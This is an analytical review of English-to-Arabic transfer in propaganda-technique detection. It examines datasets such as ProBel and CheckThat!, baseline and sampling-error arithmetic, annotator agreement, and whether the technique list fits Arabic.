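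Meta-learning itself adds 1.3 points in Arabic, but the 68 test texts probably have about 210 labels, so the margin of error is around 7 points either way. The effect also depends on the models in the ensemble. Meta-learning lowered the Arabic score from 44.2 to 34.7 with models of the GPT-2 type and raised it from 37.7 to 43.2 with translation-type models such as mBART. The 2-point gains in Polish and Russian are more consistent with the claim, but those test sets are small too.

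The single models may also have been poorly trained. XLM-R scored only 36.1 on English after training on English, but 48.3 in the few-shot setting, while the ensemble's English score hardly changed between the two settings. The few-shot results therefore give a fairer comparison. In that setting, the ensemble scored 57.0 in Arabic with meta-learning and 56.9 without it. XLM-R scored 51.1, and the system that Hromadka and colleagues built for the 2023 competition scored 55.6.

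### The same techniques for every text

Giving every text the same labels works surprisingly well on this dataset too. Aldabbas and colleagues count 404 texts with loaded language and 269 with name calling among the 517 Arabic training texts, which have 1,609 labels in total. A program that gave every training text these two labels would get a micro-F1 of 2 × 673 / (1,034 + 1,609), or 50.9%. If the test texts have a similar mix of labels, this program would match the best result obtained without Arabic labels.

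Labelling every English training text with the seven most common techniques would score 59.1, slightly more than the ensemble scored on the English test articles. A constant answer can do this well because long articles often contain many techniques, and the English training texts contain 5.5 on average. It would score equally on the English test articles and their German, French and Italian translations, since translating an article doesn't change its labels. The ensemble's nearly equal scores in these four languages are therefore weak evidence that it recognises the techniques equally well in each.

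Unlike the experiment on the Gaza posts, MultiProp is suitably designed to test transfer, at least in Polish, Russian and Arabic. But its micro-F1 scores don't show whether a model recognises techniques or has only learned which ones are common. Aldabbas and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also found that the ensembles with the extra neural network score lower on micro-F1 but higher on macro-F1.

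## A controlled comparison of English and Arabic training, 2026

Because none of the experiments above trained a model on Arabic labels and tested it on English, they can't show whether the losses come from English training in particular or from any change of language. In August 2026, Kmainasi and colleagues published ProBel, a collection with the same tasks and 23 techniques in both languages, and tested transfer in both directions. Training on English alone left their model worse at Arabic than it had been without any training, while training on Arabic alone improved its results in English on every task except the yes-or-no one.

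### From PropXplain to ProBel

ProBel extends a dataset from *PropXplain* (Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) that had only yes-or-no labels and a short explanation for each. The Arabic half of that dataset combines the news paragraphs of ArPro with about 7,000 new ones and 5,700 tweets about the Israeli–Palestinian war. The English half consists of sentences from 250 news articles. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the explanations based on the human labels. To make ProBel, Kmainasi and colleagues added technique and span labels in both languages, along with 97 more English articles.

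| | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 18,453 | 18,775 or 20,077 |
| Test texts | 1,326 | 3,993 |
| Kind of text | News paragraphs and tweets | News sentences |
| Average length in words | 32.6 | 23.8 |
| Texts with propaganda | 63.7% | 28.0% |
| Techniques per propaganda text | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Spans per propaganda text | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Two tables in the ProBel paper give different sizes for the English training set. The paper also describes this set as 4.2 times larger than the Arabic one, which matches neither size. But one of the two sizes, 18,775, is 4.2 times the 4,472 English training sentences in the older PropXplain dataset. The comparison was therefore probably meant to be with PropXplain's English set, and 18,775 is probably the size used.

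Either way, the two languages have about the same number of training texts, but the averages in the table imply that the Arabic texts contain about 35,000 labelled spans of propaganda and the English texts about 8,000.

### Four versions of one model

Kmainasi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters that generates its answer as text, for example "Label: true" followed by an explanation. They trained it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. They trained each version below on five tasks at once: deciding whether a text contains propaganda, identifying which of six groups of techniques it uses, identifying which of the 23 individual techniques it uses, and marking the spans where they appear in two output formats, each a separate task.

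The first row shows zero-shot prompting, in which the untrained model is given only instructions. The scores are macro-F1 for the yes-or-no task, micro-F1 for techniques, and the older overlap-based F1 for spans, in whichever format scored higher.

| Training labels | Arabic, yes/no | Arabic, techniques | Arabic, spans | English, yes/no | English, techniques | English, spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
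| None | 43.9 | 23.8 | 9.3 | 68.3 | 12.5 | 10.8 |
| English | 40.0 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 20.3 |
| Arabic | 76.7 | 56.0 | 40.8 | 60.7 | 27.2 | 19.8 |
| Both | 76.3 | 57.5 | 41.1 | 73.5 | 27.2 | 24.1 |

Training on English cut the score for naming techniques in Arabic to a fifth of the score from prompting. Training on Arabic worked as well as training on English for naming techniques in English, and almost as well for finding spans, but it lowered the English yes-or-no score from 68.3 to 60.7.

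A score of 26.8 is poor for English training, which makes the match on English techniques less impressive. The same Qwen model reached 35.3 when it used a classification layer instead of generating its answers, and the much smaller BERT reached 29.3.

The prompting scores also depend heavily on the prompt. When a single prompt asked for all five answers and let the untrained model reason first, the model scored 64.2 on the Arabic yes-or-no task and 59.8 on the English one. The Arabic-trained version scored 60.7 in English, which is slightly better than the untrained model did with this prompt but worse than it did with another. The English-trained version scored lower in Arabic than the untrained model did with any prompt the team tried.

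### More English tasks, worse Arabic

Kmainasi and colleagues also trained versions on only some of the tasks. The table gives each version's yes-or-no scores in the language it was not trained on.

| Tasks in the training data | English training, Arabic test | Arabic training, English test |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 54.4 | 63.8 |
| Yes/no, groups and techniques | 50.0 | 60.8 |
| Spans | 31.3 | 64.9 |
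| All five | 40.0 | 60.7 |

With yes-or-no labels alone, English training raised the Arabic score 10 points above the 43.9 from the standard prompt. This version had some ability to detect propaganda in Arabic, since random answers average at most 50 on this test set, however often they are yes. English training harmed Arabic performance when it included techniques and spans. Scores varied much less among the versions trained on Arabic.

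One possible reason is that each added task means more training on English, which may weaken the model's existing abilities in Arabic. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) found something similar with hate speech. They trained a newer Qwen model on 36 English datasets and report that a smaller version of this data may transfer better to other languages.

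The instructions also changed with the language. QCRI, the Qatari institute behind ProBel, says in the notes published with the bilingual model that Arabic texts come with a system prompt specialised for Arabic. A version trained only on English would not have seen this prompt before the test. The Arabic-trained versions would not have seen the English prompt either, but they still performed adequately on English texts.

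Part of the loss on the yes-or-no task may be unrelated to Arabic. The version trained only on English yes-or-no labels scored 71.1 on ProBel's English test set but 59.3 on the older English test set from PropXplain, although about 28% of the texts in each set contain propaganda. Its score fell 12 points between the two English sets, compared with 17 points in Arabic. The older test set may be harder, since a version trained on the older English data scored only 64.1 on it.

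### Does the share of propaganda explain the loss?

Propaganda makes up 28.0% of the English training examples but 61.3% of the Arabic test texts. If a model learned only the English share and flagged 28% of the Arabic texts at random, its F1 for propaganda would be 2 × 0.28 × 0.613 / (0.28 + 0.613), or 0.38. Its F1 for the remaining texts would be 2 × 0.72 × 0.387 / (0.72 + 0.387), or 0.50. The average is 0.44, slightly better than the 0.400 of the version trained on all five English tasks.

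That version could therefore have had no ability in Arabic, but its score doesn't prove this. The table lists hypothetical models for the same test set, which has 813 texts with propaganda and 513 without.

| Hypothetical model | Texts flagged | Correctly flagged | Recall, propaganda | Recall, other texts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 28% at random | 371 | 228 | 28% | 72% | 44 |
| Flags 18% at random | 233 | 143 | 18% | 82% | 40 |
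| Flags very few, always correctly | 96 | 96 | 12% | 100% | 40 |
| Flags almost everything | 1,293 | 793 | 98% | 3% | 40 |
| Has the same recall as in English | 558 | 476 | 59% | 84% | 68 |

Three very different models have a macro-F1 score of 40. Telling them apart would require the precision and recall for each class, which that score combines into one number.

The last row shows the effect of label shift alone. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the term only where texts with a given label stay alike. In that case, the model would recognise the same share of each class in Arabic as in English. If it flagged as many English texts as the annotators did, its English score of 71.2 implies a recall of about 59% for propaganda and 84% for other texts. With the same recall, it would score 68 in Arabic. If it flagged between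 20% and 36% of the English texts, the predicted Arabic score would be between 65 and 72.

Label shift alone would thus explain a drop of only a few points, not 31. Recall must also have changed, and comparing each class's recall in the two languages would show which class was affected. If the model missed far more propaganda in Arabic but still labelled most neutral texts correctly, it was predicting "not propaganda" too often.

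The technique scores suggest the same. The baseline that labels every text as loaded language scores 46.6, which implies that the Arabic test texts have about 1,570 technique labels. A program that assigned techniques at random, at the rate they occur in the English test set, would score about 10. The English-trained model scored 4.7, so it must have output fewer labels than such a program would, or chosen them badly. Any model that tended to output loaded language would have been right about half the time.

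The different shares of propaganda don't easily explain why transfer worked better from Arabic to English, either. A model that flagged 64% of the English test texts at random, matching the Arabic share, would also score about 44, while the Arabic-trained version scored 60.7. A model that ranked every text correctly but kept the other language's share of propaganda would reach only 66 in Arabic and 64 in English, so the mismatch lowers scores by about the same amount in both directions.

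In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, a study of hate speech, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) avoid this mismatch. They trained Llama 3 separately on each of 14 languages, using equal numbers of hateful and other texts for both English and Arabic. The two languages still fell into different groups. Arabic showed the most transfer to and from Persian, Urdu and Indonesian, and English to and from French, Spanish and German. But the datasets also differed in topic and annotation, so language alone may not explain the grouping.

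### Denser annotation in Arabic

The higher share of propaganda in Arabic could also reflect stricter annotators. As with ArPro and the 2019 English corpus, the Arabic texts in ProBel have about three times as many marked spans per thousand words as the English ones (59 compared with 18). Text length explains little of the difference in share, although the Arabic texts are longer and so each has more chances to contain a technique. If the English texts were as long as the Arabic ones and kept their current rate of propaganda per word, about 36% of them would contain some, compared with 64% of the Arabic texts.

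The Arabic annotation procedure favoured extra labels. Hasanain, Ahmed and Alam (2024) explain in *Can GPT-4 Identify Propaganda?* that the two reviewers who settled ArPro's labels saw every span that any of the three annotators had marked, and that the team encouraged them to add techniques the annotators had missed. The English articles had at least two annotators and one reviewer to resolve inconsistencies.

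Some of the difference is probably real, because the Arabic paragraphs include whole articles that spread or denied disputed claims. Hasanain, Ahmed and Alam chose these articles because they expected them to contain more propaganda.

If Arabic annotators label milder wording as propaganda, a model trained on English will miss many Arabic texts even if it processes Arabic perfectly. This would be more than label shift, because the kind of text labelled as propaganda would differ between the languages. Precision could help distinguish this cause from a loss of ability in Arabic. A model that applied a stricter English standard would flag few Arabic texts, but nearly all its flags would be correct, as in the third row of the table above. If the model had instead lost its ability in Arabic, only about 61% of its flags would be correct, as with the random models.

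Denser annotation doesn't explain the asymmetry by itself either. The Arabic test texts have 3.3 times as many techniques per text as the English ones. A model whose only error was to predict techniques at the other language's density would have a technique score of at most 47 in both directions, because too few labels lower F1 as much as too many. The actual scores were 4.7 and 27.2.

Two other differences fit the asymmetry better. The Arabic training data has over four times as many labelled spans as the English data, and the untrained model was better at English, at least with the standard prompt. Its English may therefore have held up better under Arabic training than its Arabic did under English training. ProBel tests neither explanation directly. Cutting the Arabic training set to the same number of spans as the English one would be one way to test the first.

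### Training on both languages

Joint training avoided the collapse, but adding the English data to the Arabic data changed the five Arabic scores by only −0.4 to +1.6 points, which is within the margin of error for 1,326 texts. Adding the Arabic data to the English data raised the English scores by 0.4 to 5.5 points, with the largest gain on the six groups of techniques.

Training on a second language can improve results in English on other tasks too. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) did 220 training runs on mathematics and on calling software functions, using models of up to eight billion parameters. Adding even one other language usually improved results in English as well. Their training texts were translations of each other, whereas ProBel's Arabic half also adds new content and many more spans, so its gains for English may not come from the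 second language itself.

In PropXplain, the English training sentences come from all 250 articles and the English test sentences from 225 of them, so every test article also contributed to training. If Kmainasi and colleagues divided the larger English collection in the same way, the English-trained version had an unfair advantage on the English test, and the scores understate how well the Arabic-trained version did by comparison.

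### Examples in the prompt, GPT-5 and Gemini

Labeled English texts can also help without any training, as examples in the prompt. Kmainasi and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen model five examples with each Arabic test text. They either chose Arabic examples at random or used a search program to find the examples in Arabic or English that were most similar to the test text.

| Examples in the prompt | Arabic, yes/no | Arabic, techniques | Arabic, spans as a list |
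|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 23.8 | 9.3 |
| Random Arabic | 59.8 | 26.5 | 16.2 |
| Similar English | 62.2 | 26.8 | 10.7 |
| Similar Arabic | 66.9 | 37.6 | 20.0 |

Overall, carefully chosen English examples in the prompt helped no more than random Arabic ones. They were slightly better on the yes-or-no task and clearly worse on spans. Both kinds raised the yes-or-no score by at least 16 points, perhaps because any solved example shows the model what kind of answer to give. Five English examples in the prompt therefore improved results on the yes-or-no task, although training on thousands of English examples had made results worse.

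The team also prompted GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without examples, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Their developers have since released stronger models, so these scores are not an upper limit for prompting today.

| System | Arabic, yes/no | Arabic, techniques | English, yes/no | English, techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | 38.0 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 16.2 |
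| GPT-5 | 59.5 | 30.9 | 66.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 64.6 | 35.8 | 65.7 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3 | 29.7 | 66.1 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 50.5 | 21.8 | 67.3 | 28.2 |
| AraBERT or BERT, trained on the test language | 74.6 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 29.3 |
| Qwen, trained on both languages | 76.3 | 57.5 | 73.5 | 27.2 |

In English, both prompted models named techniques about as well as the trained Qwen model. In Arabic, they did worse than a program that always answers "loaded language". The difference may partly come from the dense Arabic annotation, since the prompted models had only the definitions, which don't specify how mild a phrase the annotators would still mark. Reasoning raised GPT-5's scores in Arabic but lowered Gemini's.

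AraBERT, a far smaller model trained only on Arabic labels, came within two points of the bilingual Qwen model on the yes-or-no task. With 1,326 test texts, that gap could be due to chance. Hasanain and colleagues report almost the same AraBERT score, 74.9, in *PropXplain*. AraBERT was well behind on spans, at 24.9 against 41.1. A small Arabic encoder trained on Arabic labels therefore does nearly as well as anything in ProBel at yes-or-no detection in Arabic, and the English half of the data is hardly needed for that task.

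### Which techniques the scores reflect

Kmainasi and colleagues report the F1 of each technique for the version trained on both languages.

| Technique | Arabic test texts | F1 in Arabic | English test texts | F1 in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 675 | 79.8 | 441 | 44.0 |
| Name calling | 206 | 56.2 | 291 | 29.1 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 159 | 27.2 | 106 | 5.3 |
| Questioning the reputation | 99 | 52.1 | 73 | 11.5 |
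| Causal oversimplification | 58 | 3.3 | 40 | 0.0 |
| Doubt | 46 | 8.0 | 119 | 13.5 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 19 | 8.0 | 84 | 12.1 |
| Techniques with fewer than 20 texts, average | – | 3.6 | – | 0.9 |

Fourteen techniques have fewer than 20 test texts in Arabic, and 11 of them score zero. In English, 11 techniques are this rare, and ten of them score zero. Rarity is only one source of difficulty. In Arabic, questioning the reputation has fewer texts than exaggeration but scores almost twice as high. Rare techniques can also score zero in other languages. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), guilt by association has an F1 of zero in Bulgarian, Polish and Russian, with 22 to 32 examples in each language.

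Loaded language and name calling make up more than half of the Arabic technique labels and about half of the English ones, so the Arabic-trained version's success with English techniques could come mostly from these two. ProBel's results by technique cover only the bilingual version, so they can't show whether any of the rarer techniques transferred.

### A generative model instead of an encoder

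ProBel does not measure how well multilingual encoders transfer. Kmainasi and colleagues did not test mBERT or XLM-R, and their two small encoders, AraBERT and BERT, each worked in only one language. They therefore showed the asymmetry in only one generative model.

Encoders may behave differently from generative models, especially on spans. *Rethinking what Matters* (2025) compares the encoder XLM-R with Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, two generative models more than ten times its size, after the same fine-tuning. XLM-R scored 49.1 at finding names in other languages, compared with 31.6 for Llama and 35.9 for Gemma. All three scored between 54.6 and 56.5 at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

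In *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models* (2025), encoders trained only on English also came close to those trained in 25 languages, reaching 95% to 99% of their scores on three sentence-level benchmarks. However, these benchmarks test general reasoning about short texts, not the detection of propaganda techniques, which annotators in two languages may mark differently.

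Qwen could already do the task to some extent in Arabic, and English training damaged that ability. An encoder couldn't fail in quite the same way, because it starts with an untrained classifier and has no such ability to lose. The data already exists to test whether mBERT and XLM-R still do badly when fine-tuned on ProBel's English half and tested on its Arabic half.

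## What small and uneven datasets allow one to conclude

Models trained on English labels have mostly done worse in Arabic than in English, or worse than models trained on Arabic labels. Such a drop measures the effect of language only if nothing else changed between training and test. The table lists what else changed in six of the experiments.

| Test | Text, training → test | Topics | Technique list | Test size | Propaganda, training → test | Arabic labels for tuning |
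|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, 2022 | English news → Arabic tweets | Not matched | 18 → 20 | 51 tweets | 24% of sentences → 81% of tweets | Probably |
| European news, 2023 | News in six languages → news in Spanish, Greek and Georgian | Similar | 23, four missing from the English data | 123 articles | Over half of paragraphs → not published | No Arabic test |
| Memes, 2024 | English memes → Arabic memes | Similar | Same 20 | 100 memes | 1.7 → 1.3 techniques per meme | No |
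| CheckThat!, 2024 | English news articles → Arabic news paragraphs | Different | 23, four probably missing from the English data | 1,642 paragraphs | Not reported → 1.3 spans per paragraph | Yes, at least for validation |
| MultiProp, 2025 | English and German news → Arabic tweets and translated articles | Not matched | Same 18 | 68 texts | 100% → 100% of texts | Unclear |
| ProBel, 2026 | English news sentences → Arabic news paragraphs and tweets | Partly shared | Same 23 | 1,326 texts | 28% → 61% of texts | None reported |

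(The 81% is for the Arabic training tweets of 2022, because the share in the 51 test tweets is not known.)

### Language never changed alone

The meme competition comes closest to changing only the language, but how often each technique appears also changes, and the Arabic test set is very small. ProBel has a large test set and a single list of techniques, but propaganda is more than twice as common in its Arabic half.

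In CheckThat! the Arabic test set differs from the English training data in several ways at once. To keep the test sets comparable with the training articles, Piskorski and colleagues covered the war in Ukraine, climate change, COVID-19 and abortion in every test language except Arabic. The Arabic paragraphs cover 14 broad topics, including sport and lifestyle. The teams for the other languages chose articles in which they expected many persuasion techniques, while the Arabic team drew many of its paragraphs at random from a large news collection.

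Most of the Arabic paragraphs come from different articles, so annotators saw them without the surrounding text. A phrase that recurs throughout an article may occur only once in a paragraph, which may be why repetition makes up only 0.5% of the Arabic labels, compared with about 6% in Bulgarian and Portuguese.

The surplus of neutral sentences in the English news corpus lowered the scores on the 2022 tweets, but the large share of loaded language in the Arabic CheckThat! paragraphs probably raised the scores there. The effect of language alone could therefore be larger or smaller than the published drops in score.

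Experiments with translated texts better separate the causes of the performance loss, because translation changes the language but keeps the topics and labels. When Chaterjee and colleagues translated English memes into Arabic, their model lost 5 to 11 points, and it lost another 13 or 14 on real Arabic memes. This is the best available estimate of how much of the loss each cause accounts for, but it comes from one model, one kind of text and 100 Arabic memes.

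### How much a score varies between samples

A test score estimates how well a system would do on all texts of the same kind. A different sample of texts would give a somewhat different score. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023), one of several works that compare ways to calculate the size of this variation, notes that most studies don't report it.

In the 2022 competition on Arabic tweets, for example, the best systems had a micro-F1 near 0.6 on 323 tweets. Micro-F1 isn't a simple proportion, but treating it as one gives a usable estimate of the sampling error. The standard error of a proportion *p* over *n* independent trials is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The tweets have 566 labels, counting "no technique" as a label. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 566, the standard error is 0.021, so about 95% of samples would give a score within 0.04 of the true one. Labels in the same tweet aren't independent,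 however, and if each tweet counts as a single trial, the margin grows to 0.053.

In the ranking by Alam and colleagues, the winner scored 0.649 and Mittal and Nakov came second with 0.609. If the organisers had tested each system on a separate set of 323 tweets, the margin of error for the difference would be about 0.057, larger than the gap of 0.040. They tested both on the same tweets, which reduces the margin because an unusually easy sample raises both scores. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 from sample to sample, the margin is 0.040, equal to the gap. The winner's lead could therefore be due to the particular tweets in the test set.

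A paired test would give a firmer answer, but it needs both systems' predictions for every tweet. Kmainasi and colleagues ran such tests on ProBel's yes-or-no task, using McNemar's method. It uses only the texts that exactly one of two systems gets right, and calculates how often a fair coin would split them so unevenly. On the 1,326 Arabic texts, the untrained Llama 3.1 was right and GPT-5 wrong 251 times, and the reverse happened 197 times. Llama led by 54 texts, or 4.1 percentage points, and a fair coin would produce a split this uneven with a probability of 0.012.

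If the proportions were the same in 323 tweets, the split would be about 61 to 48, and the probability about 0.25. Two systems fine-tuned on the same tweets would probably disagree less often than Llama and GPT-5. If they disagreed on only 15% of the 323 tweets, a 4-point lead would mean a split of about 31 to 18 and a probability near 0.09, still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that such underpowered comparisons are common in language processing. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. By the estimate above, a test on 323 tweets would detect a real 4-point difference only about half the time. Card and colleagues add that low power also makes exaggerated findings more likely, because a small real difference reaches significance mainly when chance enlarges it.

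Sampling error is not a plausible explanation for the largest losses, such as the ProBel model's collapse on Arabic after training on English, or the near-total failure of Mittal and Nakov's zero-shot model, even though the sample was only 51 tweets in the latter case.

The number of labels can make a test set look larger than it is. The English test set in CheckThat! has 2,599 spans, but they come from 98 articles, and one writer's habits can affect dozens of spans. *RDMA* (2025), a paper on finding rare diseases in health records, accounts for this by resampling whole documents. It draws them at random, with repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, then recomputes micro-F1. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the scores form the 95% confidence interval.

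Even a correct confidence interval applies only to texts from the same source, which for the 2022 competition means tweets from the same news outlets and period. It also leaves out random variation between training runs, which changed some of the 2023 scores by about 3 points.

### Techniques with fewer than 20 examples

Fifteen of the 20 techniques have fewer than 20 spans in the 323 test tweets, and six of those have none. If a model finds 10 of 19 spans of a technique, its recall is 53%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 73%, so the model could be either poor or fairly good at detecting that technique.

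When a technique has few examples, a score of zero is weak evidence that a model cannot detect it. A model that can find 45% of cases will miss all five examples in a set of five about one time in 20. Together, the many zeros in ProBel show that the model is bad at rare techniques, but they can't show which ones it is unable to detect.

F1 for a rare technique can change sharply with one text. Appeal to fear occurs in 19 of ProBel's Arabic test texts, and the model's F1 for it is 8.0. The model would get this score if it predicted the technique six times and was right once. If two of the six predictions were right, the score would double.

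This instability also affects macro-F1. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) reports that macro-averaged scores need more samples than micro-averaged ones before their confidence intervals become reliable. This is a problem for propaganda datasets, because a classifier can inflate its micro-F1 by always giving the same answer.

Collecting more text at random is a slow way to get enough examples of rare techniques. ArPro has 25 examples of straw man in 8,000 paragraphs, so at that rate a test set with 100 examples would need 32,000 paragraphs. The problem also occurs outside Arabic. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* has 7,412 labelled instances, an average of almost 300 for each of its 25 techniques, but they are distributed very unevenly.

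### How far annotators agree

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement expected by chance: α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each mark name calling in 10% of paragraphs. They would disagree on 18% of paragraphs by chance, so if they actually disagree on 9%, alpha is 0.5, even though they give the same answer for 91%.

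Piskorski and colleagues report an alpha of 0.404 for CheckThat! as a whole, well below the recommended 0.667. Alpha was 0.168 for English, 0.197 for Bulgarian, 0.470 for Slovene and 0.587 for Portuguese. They give no figure for Arabic, but Hasanain and colleagues report agreement for ArPro, which comes from the same sources. Three annotators labelled each paragraph, and their alpha was 0.243 for the techniques and 0.296 for whether the paragraph contained any propaganda.

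Gamma measures how well annotators agree on spans. It matches their spans to minimize disagreement about position and label, then compares the remaining disagreement with that for randomly placed spans. Agreement measures differ in their assumptions (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*), so a gamma of 0.5 doesn't mean the same as an alpha of 0.5.

In ProBel, agreement (gamma) between each annotator and the final labels is 0.546 for Arabic and 0.535 for English. The reviewers who settled the final labels had seen the annotators' spans, so agreement between annotators working independently must be lower. When Da San Martino and colleagues had four people independently annotate six English articles, gamma was only 0.31 for labelled spans. They considered this low, even though they describe gamma as a pessimistic measure.

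Low agreement between annotators limits the score a model can reach. For the yes-or-no task in ArPro, this limit can be estimated roughly from how often annotators disagreed. About 63% of the paragraphs contain propaganda according to the final labels. Two annotators who each said yes that often at random would disagree on 2 × 0.63 × 0.37, or 47%, of the paragraphs. An alpha of 0.296 then implies that two trained native speakers actually disagreed on about 33%.

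Annotators agreed better with the final labels, with an average alpha of 0.622. By the same calculation, a typical annotator matched the final label on about 82% of paragraphs, and the annotator with the lowest agreement matched it on about 75%. In Al-Henaki and colleagues' comparison, AraBERT matched it on 76.9% of the test paragraphs. A small encoder trained on Arabic labels is already close to an individual annotator, so a gain of a few more points on this test may be weak evidence that it detects propaganda better.

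A model could score above 82%, because it can learn the reviewers' habits and match their labels better than an annotator does. But it can't learn choices that the reviewers might have made differently on another day. These datasets don't show how many such choices there are, because they have no second, independent set of final labels. One curator reconciled each CheckThat! document outside Arabic, and ArPro's two reviewers worked together.

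### Did the curators fix the labels?

Piskorski and colleagues reply that their alpha describes the labels before curation. Curators then reconciled the annotations, and the team searched for remaining errors. A program grouped passages with similar meanings and flagged those with unusual labels. The team also compared label frequencies across languages, sorted the texts alphabetically to find near-identical ones with different labels, and had its most experienced annotators check random samples.

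This is a fair reply, because two careless mistakes lower alpha but a review can correct them. However, the measured gain from the extra checks is tiny. A score for how consistently similar passages are labelled rose from 0.608 to 0.611, or from 0.279 to 0.284 when loaded language and name calling are excluded. These figures exclude Arabic, and they don't measure the effect of the curators' first reconciliation.

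The checks also found some disagreements that matter more for transfer, because teams working in different languages had understood a technique differently or marked spans of different lengths. As with the denser Arabic annotation in ProBel, these differences make a model trained on English labels score lower, however well it processes Arabic. The Arabic annotators had also been trained differently from the rest.

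### Does the technique list fit Arabic?

Hasanain and colleagues applied a list of 23 propaganda techniques, drawn up for English and other European news, to Arabic news. They wrote Arabic guidelines with Arabic news examples and gave annotators the label "Other" for propaganda that fitted none of the techniques. The number of spans labelled "Other" would be the most direct evidence of whether the list fits Arabic propaganda poorly, but their table of technique counts does not include it.

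According to Kmainasi and colleagues, the three most common techniques cover 94.8% of the Arabic texts with propaganda and 67.0% of the English ones. This gap has several possible explanations. Arabic news may rely more on emotive wording, and annotators may have used the "loaded language" label as a catch-all for devices that the list of techniques describes poorly. Denser annotation of the Arabic texts would also raise their figure.

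The list could be tested with a device such as religious quotation. In *God says we are right!*, Fawzi, Ross and Magdy (2026) studied about 124 million tweets from accounts that Twitter had suspended and linked to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Turkey and Iran. They found hundreds of thousands of Arabic tweets quoting the Quran or Hadith (reports of the prophet Muhammad's words and actions), then read the 3,973 that also named a country, leader or movement. Many were not political, but others used the quotation to praise a government or attack its opponents.

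One verse describes how God destroys a society whose elite disobeys him. Saudi accounts tweeted it with hashtags against Qatar, and an Iranian account used it against Saudi Arabia. An annotator could reasonably label these tweets as appeal to authority, appeal to fear, slogans (for the hashtag), or nothing. Appeal to authority is the obvious label, but the tweets differ from the example that Piskorski and colleagues give for it, in which a writer wants to add a doctrine to the creed because the Pope said it was true. That example states both the claim and the authority, while in the tweets only a hashtag or a short comment connects the verse to a present-day country.

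The list therefore has labels for such tweets, but annotators may not choose the same one, and a model trained on English news would see few similar examples. This is a conjecture, because Fawzi and colleagues did not apply the list. Any effect on existing scores is probably small. Tweets with religious quotations make up less than 1% of each country's collection, although the search missed some, and only 210 of ArPro's 8,000 paragraphs are about religion.

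A revised set of labels might help in both English and Arabic. In *Automatic propaganda detection*, a thesis on both languages, Fouad (2025) names annotation errors and fine-grained labels among the main difficulties. Fouad proposes refined labels with new guidelines, and distinguishes between propaganda and persuasion, which the existing datasets treat as the same thing.

### Dialects and a single group of annotators

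The Arabic results apply mainly to Standard Arabic, the language of news and official writing. Everyday speech and many social media posts are in dialects, which can differ considerably in vocabulary and grammar. ArPro contains little dialect, and the 2022 tweets came from news outlets. ProBel's tweets are more likely to contain dialect, but Kmainasi and colleagues report one score for all Arabic texts. Since mBERT and XLM-R were also trained mostly on Standard Arabic, transfer to dialects may well be worse than the published scores suggest.

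Most of the Arabic labels come from one group of institutions. Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, helped create the 2022 tweet dataset, ArPro, the ArAIEval data, the Arabic part of CheckThat!, PropXplain and ProBel. Several of these datasets share texts or sources, and the studies by Al-Henaki and Aldabbas and their colleagues reuse the labels. These shared origins make the Arabic datasets easier to compare, but when a model does well on two of them, the results are only partly independent.

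The choice of annotators could matter especially for political texts. Da San Martino and colleagues noticed that people tend to overlook propaganda they agree with, and the campaigns that Fawzi and colleagues studied frequently target Qatar. The Qatari datasets show no sign of such a bias, but they offer no way to check for one. The labels on the Facebook posts about Gaza differed greatly from team to team. If teams from two or three other Arab countries relabeled a few hundred ArPro paragraphs, the results would show whether ArPro's labels depend as much on who assigned them.
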